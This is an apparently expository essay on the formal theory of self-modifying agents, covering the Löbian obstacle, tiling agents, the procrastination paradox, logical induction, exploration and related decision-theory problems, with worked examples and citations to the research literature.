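An agent that relies on estimates will sometimes choose a slightly worse option, which usually does little harm. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the harm can grow exponentially if the agent can choose to rewrite itself.

Their agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts the future, so that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. From any point on, it can therefore collect at most 1/(1 − γ), measured from that point. It never makes a choice that looks worse than the best one by more than ε. In the worst case, the value it has lost by step t, measured from step t onwards, is about

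$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the agent can collect at most 10 from any point on. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 by step 45, and all 10 by step 67. The agent could accept a rewrite that makes it worthless from step 67 onwards, because losing 10 units that far ahead counts for less than 0.01 at the first step. After the change, the future agent may have no reason to undo it.

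Wrong beliefs or slightly wrong goals don't have this effect if the agent optimises perfectly. Such an agent never accepts a rewrite that looks worse by its own standards. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most about 0.2 in this example, however much time passes.

When deciding on rewrites, a Gödel machine with slightly wrong axioms resembles this second agent, while a machine that accepts rewrites on noisy test scores is closer to the first. This is only a limited argument for demanding proof, because Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case for an agent that can change itself in any way, discounts the future and has no human to correct it. They don't show that a typical agent would deteriorate like this.

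### What cheaper proofs change

When Schmidhuber revised his paper in 2006, he answered the objection that computers couldn't prove non-trivial theorems without human help at crucial points. That objection is now much weaker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean. Claude had a human proof to work from, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995.

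Formal verification, which means proving that a program meets an exact specification, also takes less expert effort than it used to. The proofs for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the new proofs run to 180 million lines.

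Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. A Gödel machine could likewise use a language model to search for proofs without anyone having to trust the model.

But a proof that code meets a specification establishes much less than the target theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A program that ignored its input and stopped at once would also meet that specification. To prove that a rewrite raises expected utility, the machine also needs a model of the world, a utility function and a comparison between making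 the rewrite and continuing the search.

The library proofs also rely on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and anything outside such a model can still go wrong. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran many test inputs through a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that the verified program needs to run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells help with these choices, but their point agrees with Hibbard's objection to proofs about the environment.

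Proofs that take less computation help a Gödel machine most with rewrites that speed up its program without changing its behaviour. The machine can prove that the old and new code always give the same output and that the new code takes fewer steps. If an axiom states that finishing sooner never lowers utility, the proof needs few other assumptions about the world, because the outputs have equal value and cancel in the comparison. When a rewrite changes what the machine does, the comparison depends on facts about the world. If the rewrite installs a new proof searcher, the machine must also establish that it can trust the new searcher's proofs.

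## The Löbian obstacle to trusting an equally strong reasoner

Suppose a program that acts only on proofs could hand its work to a faster program with the same axioms and rules of inference. The first program has as much reason to trust the other's proofs as its own. But it cannot prove that the conclusions of those proofs are true, so it cannot show that handing over the work is a good idea. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted to model an AI that approves building a successor much like itself, which then does the same. They called such programs tiling agents because the design repeats like tiles.

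### Acting only on a proof that the goal will be met

In their model, an agent with a formal theory T and a goal G takes an action only if it has found a proof in T of

$$a \rightarrow G$$

where *a* is the statement that the agent takes that action. If G is "the utility is at least 7", the agent is a satisficer that requires a proof, as Fallenstein points out in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*.

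This rule avoids the 5-and-10 problem. With a threshold of 7, the agent can prove from the code of world() that taking the 10 meets the goal, so it takes the 10. To take the 5, it would need a proof that taking the 5 yields at least 7. If it acted on such a proof, it would get 5, and T would have proved something false. A spurious proof that the 10 yields nothing can't make the agent take the 5, because the agent only needs to know what follows from the action it takes.

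The protection depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, the agent may still take the 5, and with a threshold of 20, it never finds a proof it can act on.

The problem also returns if the agent compares two actions. A "meliorizer" has a fallback action and takes it unless it can prove that some other action yields more. Suppose the fallback is to take the 10. If the meliorizer finds a proof that taking the 5 yields 5 and a spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 1, it takes the 5. Fallenstein notes that Slepnev's example of a spurious proof is easy to adapt to this case.

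### Why the agent cannot approve an equal

Suppose an agent can build a successor that will choose one of ten treatments for a patient. The goal G is for the patient to recover. Both programs use the theory T and the same rule for acting. Let b be the statement that the successor chooses a particular treatment. The first agent might try to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code lets it choose a treatment only after finding a proof that the treatment will work. So b → □(b → G).
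2. Whatever T proves is true. So □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. From lines 1 and 2, if the successor chooses this treatment, the patient recovers.
4. The same holds for the other nine treatments, and the successor will choose one of them. So if I build the successor, the patient recovers.

The agent can easily prove line 1 from the successor's code, but line 2 is the obstacle. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if it already proves b → G. The agent doesn't know which treatment the successor will choose, so it needs line 2 for all ten. It could therefore approve the successor only if it could already prove that any of the ten treatments would work if the successor chose it, in which case it wouldn't matter how the successor chose.

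Adding line 2 to T as an axiom for every sentence P doesn't help. The enlarged theory would prove □P → P for every P, where □ now refers to the enlarged theory itself. By Löb's theorem it would then prove every P, including "0 = 1", so it would be inconsistent.

The first agent could avoid line 2 by working out exactly which treatment the successor will choose and checking that treatment directly. But a successor is most useful when it can find answers that the first agent can't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the "Vingean principle" that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose actions the first agent can't predict. Trust must then come from general facts about how the successor chooses.

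*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how strange this result is, using an agent with two parts. One is a simple fallback policy, such as doing nothing. The other is a clever component that suggests actions, which the designers don't fully trust. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that it has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback.

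The designers can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, provided they believe that T is sound. The agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor with the same design, because it cannot prove that T is sound. In this model, an action also determines the agent's next internal state, so the agent must justify even leaving its own code unchanged.

In the last section, a rewrite that made a program faster without changing its output was easy to justify because the outputs cancelled. Nothing cancels under the goal-proof rule, which requires a proof that the goal will be met regardless of the alternative. Fallenstein and Soares's agent does make a comparison, but against a fixed fallback policy. If the fallback is instead to keep searching for proofs, the agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that its target theorem is very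 difficult to prove.

### Successors with weaker theories

The agent can approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ will draw only true conclusions. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on.

This chain ends after seven rewrites, when the theory is T₀. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only delays the end. Numbering the theories with infinite ordinals doesn't prevent it either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent one level above all the finite ones could approve a successor at level 7 or level 7 million, but that choice would fix the number of rewrites left. Each new version can also prove less than the one before, which is odd for self-improvement.

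### The postponement problem

An endless chain of theories would avoid this limit, but it can cause a new problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button at some time, no matter when. The agent can press the button now or leave it for its next version, which will be in the same position.

The agent reasons that if it waits, the next version will either press the button or find a proof that a later version will. If the agent trusts that proof, the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

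The same argument applies to any endless chain of theories. Suppose T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on can each describe the whole sequence of agents, and each proves that everything the next theory proves is true. Then T₁ proves that the first agent can safely wait, T₂ proves the same for the second agent, and so on. The button is never pressed, so all these theories have proved something false. The theories in an endless chain can therefore all be sound only if each theory's trust in the next is limited in some way.

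An agent that uses standard set theory avoids this problem. It cannot prove that its next version's proofs are reliable, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. A good solution therefore has to let an agent approve safe successors without letting it postpone a task forever. Moser and colleagues describe the two dangers for an agent that reasons about its successors as inconsistency and conservatism.

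### Endless chains with limited trust

Fallenstein and Soares report that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is right about certain statements. These are statements that some property holds at every time, where a computation can check the property for any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, because if it is false, the world has been destroyed by some definite time. "Someone will press the button" does not have this form, because no finite wait can show that it is false. The agents therefore don't have to trust one another's proofs that the button will be pressed, so the postponement argument fails.

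Each theory proves that the next one is reliable in this limited sense, and the sequence of theories never ends, so the agents can keep rewriting themselves indefinitely. However, each agent can rely on its successor's proofs only for statements of this kind.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise discounted utility. Let action a yield utility uₜ(a) at step t, between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be the weight on that step, where the weights have a finite sum. Let f be the fallback. Then a is at least as good as f exactly when, for every pair of cutoffs m and n,

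$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,u_t(a)+\sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,u_t(f)$$

The left side gives a the highest possible utility at every step after m, and the right side gives f no utility after n. If a is worse than f, the inequality fails once both cutoffs are late enough. So if the utilities and weights are computable, the claim that a is at least as good as f has the required form.

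Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the button yields 1 at every step from the moment someone presses it. Waiting yields 0 at the first step, so it can be worth at most 1/2 in total. Pressing the button now is worth 3/4 after two steps, which is enough to disprove the claim that waiting is at least as good. Discounting solves the problem because delay lowers the total value, so it doesn't help an agent that doesn't care when its goal is achieved.

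The agent must also be able to prove some basic facts about its surroundings. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that this is possible when the environment is a causal graph with a particular structure. A causal graph represents events and the influences between them. Soares also simplifies the conditions under which a meliorizer can build another meliorizer.

### Trust with an unspecified limit

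Parametric polymorphism, another approach from the 2013 paper, uses a single theory for all the agents, with a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. We can think of κ as the number of levels of trust that remain. When an agent considers a successor's proof, it treats the conclusion as holding for κ − 1 instead of κ. The successor's proofs also use κ, because they don't depend on its value.

According to *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so every agent can build another like itself. This is the paper's reply to the objection that the chain must still be finite because some agent will eventually discover that κ has run out. The approach removes the gradual loss of strength in T₇, T₆, T₅ and so on, but its guarantees depend on a number whose value none of the agents can know.

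In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) calls the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". He suspects this is unavoidable without fundamentally changing the problem.

### Shorter proofs and shorter horizons

An agent could limit its trust to short proofs. For any fixed length k and any sentence P, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most k characters, then P". One way to prove this is to check every text of at most k characters. If none is a proof of P, the statement is true because its premise is false. If one is, T proves P, and the statement follows. But an agent that did this would have completed the successor's search before building the successor.

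A single argument covering every length would avoid that work, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Duclaux and colleagues also use, rules this out in the cases that matter. For statements that T could not prove anyway, T cannot prove that this form of trust holds for all sufficiently large k.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing exact self-verification with a less demanding standard, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This may be enough for a system that people inspect regularly, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens after the period ends, including whether the successor will then choose a good successor of its own.

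An agent can also replace certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system in which an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which avoids part of the Löbian obstacle. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that the postponement problem affects this system in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

### When a proof licenses an action

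Weaver looks for the difficulty in the rule that connects proofs to actions. He imagines a machine M that reasons in a theory S and may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M now knows that A has a proof in S, but it cannot conclude that A is true, so it has to check the proof line by line even though it knows what the result will be.

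The machine can have the same trouble with its own reasoning. It may have a short argument that A has a proof in S, while the proof itself is too long to write out. Both cases have an easy solution, which is to let M act when it proves either A or "A has a proof in S". But this solution fails in two other cases:

- **Infinitely many instances.** M proves that, for every number n, S proves A(n). It still cannot conclude that A(n) holds for every n, which is the condition for acting.
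- **An either-or statement.** M proves "either A is true or A has a proof in S". Each possibility should be enough for M to act, but M may not be able to prove either one separately.

Weaver's solution uses warranted assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a formal proof in any particular theory. W(A) means "A is assertible". Weaver's system allows the step from A to W(A) but has no general rule for going from W(A) back to A. Adopting such a rule would mean accepting all justifications at once, including those that used the rule itself. He also restricts the logic, so that "P or not P" is not automatically true when P mentions assertibility.

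With these restrictions, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver adds a rule that whenever A allows an action, W(A) allows it too. In the either-or case, A is assertible if it is true or if it has a proof, so M proves W(A) and can act. The infinite case works because, in this system, if every A(n) is assertible, then so is the statement that A(n) holds for every n.

This suggests that the paradox arises from treating "A has a proof in S" as what should justify acting, when an agent needs a warrant to assert A. Weaver presents his system as a repair and doesn't accuse anyone of confusing the two. The repair depends on the original theory being sound. If it is, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But if the original theory is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the system proves W(0 = 1). The designers therefore still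 have to trust the original theory, but they express that trust in the rule for acting instead of in an axiom.

Weaver acknowledges that building a successor is harder than accepting one theorem from an assistant, because the first agent must approve all the successor's future judgments. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this might mean protecting parts of its code from change.

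Weaver also gives a solution for successors that do act, using a sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly one greater than the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but the whole list is consistent because every finite part of it is. The first agent acts if it can prove that the action makes W(W(…W(G)…)) true, with W repeated κ₁ times. Its successor must prove the same thing with W repeated κ₂ times. This standard is stricter by one step, which lets the first agent approve the successor. Since none of these numbers has a definite value, Weaver regards the standards as effectively equivalent.

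### Giving up one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem requires a self-referential sentence and three facts about □, so an agent that lacks one of these may be able to avoid it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief, where □P means that an agent knows or believes P. He drops the condition □P → □□P, under which an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. This condition was called formal adequacy in the first section, and in these logics it is known as Axiom 4, or positive introspection.

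Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include this axiom and also assume either that knowledge is always true or that an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that adding self-referential sentences to these logics has absurd consequences. In the usual logic of knowledge, for example, "if the agent knows P, then P" is an axiom for every P, and the agent knows all the axioms. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every P, true or false.

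Ahrenbach proposes two replacements that omit Axiom 4. In the stronger one, an agent believes P only if it considers it possible that it knows P. In the weaker one, the agent's evidence must leave open the possibility that it knows P. Neither requires the agent to always be aware of what it believes. Ahrenbach thinks this is realistic for people and for machines with incomplete information.

Dropping Axiom 4 doesn't fully solve the problem for knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves, and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Take a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent does not know D, which is what D states. So the logic proves D, and by Ahrenbach's rule the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument,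 called the knower paradox, doesn't use Axiom 4. It doesn't apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

The designer of an agent that searches for proofs in PA cannot avoid the obstacle by removing Axiom 4, because the axiom is a fact about proofs in PA. This approach is more useful for agents whose beliefs come from something other than proofs in a fixed theory.

### Does the obstacle matter without formal proofs?

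The obstacle may be an artefact of the model, because few real agents require proof before they act. People rely on their own future judgment without proving that it is sound. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that needs only a good chance of success may therefore be able to approve a successor without proving that its own theory is reliable.

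In an online discussion, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic of the research suggested a simpler approach in which a program rejects any modification that doesn't come with a proof of safety. The program would miss some safe modifications, but the critic didn't think this was a serious restriction. Someone replied that rejecting unproven modifications is the "obvious" strategy the research started from. The Löbian obstacle arises even for changes that look plainly safe, such as building a successor that follows the same rule.

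Fallenstein and Soares argue that some form of the problem will survive in systems that don't rely on formal proof. The argument for leaving the button until later requires only trust in a successor's reasoning, and a version of it affects Christiano's probabilistic system. They also expect a self-improving AI to use formal logic when it needs to be very confident about its successor's code. This argument has some force if the AI will rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a million rewrites without one is about 37%.

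*Understanding Trust* gives some evidence on both sides. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. Their first result is that an agent that chooses a plan for every situation at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the world responds only to its outward behaviour. For example, a robot might be able to use a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it always turns left. It could instead pretend to use the soldering iron and then turn left anyway, and the two plans would be equally good.

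This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the robot has already made every decision, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. Demski and colleagues find this unrealistic, since a capable agent has to do new thinking in new situations.

An agent that makes one decision at a time may have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, the expected value of red is $4 and that of green is $2, so it chooses red. It would do better to modify itself to choose green both times.

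Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination problems don't arise. They then prove that, under several further conditions, an agent that makes one decision at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. One condition is that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will follow its usual decision rule, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally.

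A condition that is harder to accept is that the agent's estimate of how well it will do by following its rule must be at least as high as its estimate for the best specific action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent no longer has to prove that its later reasoning is sound, but the theorem assumes that it already has a high opinion of that reasoning.

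The strict obstacle therefore seems to result from requiring proof. Löb's theorem gives an agent that weighs probabilities no reason to refuse to build an equally capable successor. But such an agent still needs some justification for relying on decisions it cannot predict, and the existing theorems mostly assume one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that a self-improving system needs an accurate model of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself. Demski and colleagues look for that justification in a better account of uncertainty about the results of computations an agent has not yet carried out.

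## Replacing proof with degrees of belief about logical facts

Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 0.6, or a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1 and 0 otherwise. A long enough computation would prove which option is better, but it is probably too long for any computer to finish, so an agent that acts only on proofs would have no basis for choosing. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use this example to argue that if nobody can predict such digits better than chance, it is rational to take the 0.6.

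In most useful comparisons, as in this one, the agent has neither a proof nor a refutation when it has to act. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty. The agent could in principle work out the digit by thinking alone, which it could not do for the result of a coin toss.

Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact 1, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 1", because anything implies a provable truth. So an agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain of the digit too.

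### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal theory and revises it each day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow deductive process reveals more theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have revealed every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

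Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and decide how many shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked about 5 dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

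A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some program computes one. Each day their program simulates a growing list of traders, combines their orders and searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing.

This is possible even for sentences that refer to their own prices, because the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit otherwise, because it is false. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, its orders would not balance at any price. When its orders change continuously, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the program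 can set that price.

A logical inductor learns patterns long before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input, and running it on input n takes far longer than n days. By day n, the market still learns to give a probability close to 1 to the sentence that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares in these sentences, which always pay out eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

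If no efficient trader can find a pattern, the price approaches the overall frequency. For instance, if no efficient method predicts the 10ⁿth digit of pi, the price on day n of "that digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. *Math for AI safety* suggests using such a market for an agent facing an unfamiliar program. FairBot needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whereas a market could give that cooperation a probability of 70% and revise it as proofs come in.

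These guarantees concern only the long run. A market could list absurd prices for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, so an agent can't use the theory to decide what odds to accept tomorrow on a particular digit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

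### From prices to actions

A logical inductor only supplies beliefs. The obvious way to choose with them is to value each action by the utility the agent expects given that it takes that action, an approach known as evidential decision theory. If A is the action and the utility U is either 0 or 1, the value of action *a* is a ratio of two prices:

$$P(U = 1 \mid A = a) = \frac{P(A = a \text{ and } U = 1)}{P(A = a)}$$

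If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0 and could be given any value. *Musings on Exploration* points out that small probabilities also cause trouble, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Suppose the action would certainly yield 1 and has a probability of 0.001. The upper price should also be 0.001. If it is too low by 0.0005, the agent values the action at 0.5 instead of 1.

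Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that this revives the 5-and-10 problem. His agent faces the choice every day and takes whichever sum has the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets heavily that taking the 10 yields nothing. This lowers the estimate for the 10, so the agent takes the 5. Because the bet was conditional on taking the 10, the market cancels it and returns the stake, and the trader can repeat the bet the next day. The trader also bets, correctly, that taking the 5 yields 5. It never loses money, and no other trader is rich enough to correct the price, so the agent keeps taking the 5. As with a spurious proof, the false belief lasts because the agent acts on it.

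A reader asked whether one very rich trader was representative of the problem. Sam Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He added that this example has a simple fix, which is to keep the prices consistent with everything the deductive process has already proved. The short proof that taking the 10 yields 10 then settles the matter. But the fix doesn't help when no such proof turns up in time, and the logical inductor was meant to handle those decisions.

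### Random exploration

A more general repair is to make the agent take each action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent immediately takes any action whose market probability is below some small number ε. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher estimate. This is the chicken rule with "improbable" in place of "provably not taken". The bet against the 10 now loses money whenever this rule makes the agent take the 10, and the agent learns to take the 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

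An agent that explores sometimes takes actions it has good reason to avoid. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploring at each decision, it has about a 63% chance of exploring at least once in its first thousand decisions. *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward near the ground as examples of actions nobody should explore. A commenter defended exploration by arguing that an agent can learn mostly from the experiments of simpler agents like itself, and the author replied that the standard version still explores forever.

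The post favors an agent that explores only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and that asks a human when it suspects an action can't be undone. This is closer to how people behave, but it requires some idea of what an untried action would do, which is what the agent was missing. A comment on *What Would I Do?* explains that people can often manage without experiments because they assume the world follows simple rules and extrapolate from them. Logic alone doesn't justify that assumption, so a logical inductor has to accept some real failures to keep its estimates accurate.

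Exploration also gives misleading results when someone is predicting the agent. Garrabrant changes the 5-and-10 problem so that the agent gets the sum it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it takes the 5. Suppose ε is 1%.

| What the agent usually does | Market's probability of the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 99% | 104 | 109 |
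| Takes the 10 | 1% | 6 | 11 |

The market can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so its price is the same whether the agent takes the 5 or the 10, and in both rows the 10 pays 5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and usually gets 11, whereas an agent known to take the 5 would get about 104. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally capable opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't predict the agent's random defections, so they look profitable. As the agent defects more often, the opponent comes to expect defection and stops cooperating.

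In this setting, the troll in Troll Bridge blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses it to explore. *Musings on Exploration* calls that an unfair test, since any agent learns what its actions cause by experimenting. The objection is weaker against Garrabrant's example, where the predictor is only trying to forecast an ordinary choice.

*Predictable Exploration* proposes a two-stage fix. The agent first uses the market's early prices to choose a policy, which is a rule for acting on later prices, and it explores among policies at this stage. Others who have calculated for longer than the early market can predict which policy the agent will pick, so the agent learns what happens when others know how it will act. The post says it has no good rule for how early the first stage should be. Very early prices may be too unreliable for choosing a policy, and late ones are too hard for others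 to predict. An opponent could also cooperate or defect selectively to train the agent into a policy that suits the opponent.

### When the agent knows too much

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor forecasts the agent perfectly, including when it will explore. Suppose a bit b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows b but the predictor doesn't. The agent again takes 5 or 10. When b is 1, the agent also gets 100 if the predictor expects it would have taken the 5 had b been 0.

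| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the 5 if b = 0 and the 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that already knows b follows the first policy. If b is 0, the bonus isn't available, so the 10 is better. If b is 1, nothing it does now changes what it would have done in the other case, so the 10 is still better. Yet before learning b, it would have wanted to commit to the second policy. Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. For example, someone with no secret may still refuse to answer a question, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one.

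Updateless decision theory deals with an ordinary coin toss by choosing the whole policy from the agent's original probabilities. If b is instead the parity of a digit of pi that the agent has already computed, the agent would have to reason from its beliefs before the computation. But a logical inductor has no well-defined starting beliefs to return to, only early prices, which may be very poor. *UDT1.01* explores a "logical inductor in query mode", which replaces the growing table of prices with an algorithm that answers questions from the agent's future self. The two-stage method in *Predictable Exploration* is a cruder attempt at the same thing.

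### Conditional oracles

The agent could not keep its false belief about the 10 if it had even a tiny chance of taking the 10. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* tries to use this fact without making the agent explore.

The proposal builds on reflective oracles. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains that such an oracle reports whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is above or below a given number, even if the program queries the oracle. If the probability equals the number, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. For example, a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite will output 1 half the time.

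A conditional oracle gives the probability of one event given another. This alone would permit any answer about an action with probability zero, so the post allows only oracles that are the limit of slightly imperfect ones, in which every possible set of answers has some positive probability. In each imperfect version, the agent has at least a small chance of taking the 10, so there is a correct answer about what taking the 10 yields. That answer always favours the 10, and this remains true in the limit, so the agent takes the 10 with probability 1. The post compares this to trembling-hand equilibrium, a standard idea in game theory that keeps only strategies that still make sense if the players might occasionally make mistakes.

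The post proves that such oracles exist for any finite set of programs that always halt and ask only about one another. It also gives a proof that solves the 5-and-10 problem, but its author describes in a comment a serious flaw in the method when there are three actions. The method splits such a choice into two stages. Suppose the first stage can take 0 or pass control to the second, which can take 1/2 or 1. The best plan is to pass control and take 1, but there is also a stable solution in which the second stage takes 1/2. In the imperfect versions leading to that solution, the first stage is more likely to take 0 when the second would take 1. The first stage never takes 0 in the final solution, but the possibility that it would still keeps the second stage from taking 1.

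Another commenter was sceptical of basing a decision theory on a black box. The result identifies what is wrong with the agent's belief about the 10, but nobody can consult a conditional oracle, and the flaw affects most decisions that take more than one step.

Later work also tries to give agents usable beliefs about their own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a "grain of uncertainty", under which an agent's model of the world gives every action a positive probability after every history. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A positive probability makes the estimate for a rare action well defined but doesn't make it accurate.

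### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what an untaken action would have yielded. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, sees only the reward for the option it takes, and cares only about the reward in the current round. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

They motivate this with a choice between two options. Option 1 pays 1/2, and option 2 pays 1 if the agent's program takes option 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it takes, and the other option would then be better, so no agent can both know every logical fact and take the better option. But an agent that takes option 2 always receives 0, so a theory that counts only rewards received can ignore the payoff of 1.

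In each round t, the agent takes an option and states an estimate eₜ of the reward, and then receives rₜ. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most 0.
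2. It has grounds for every rejection. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis must do badly. If M is the set of rounds in which the agent tests it, then over the rounds T in which the agent rejects it,

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t) \rightarrow -\infty$$

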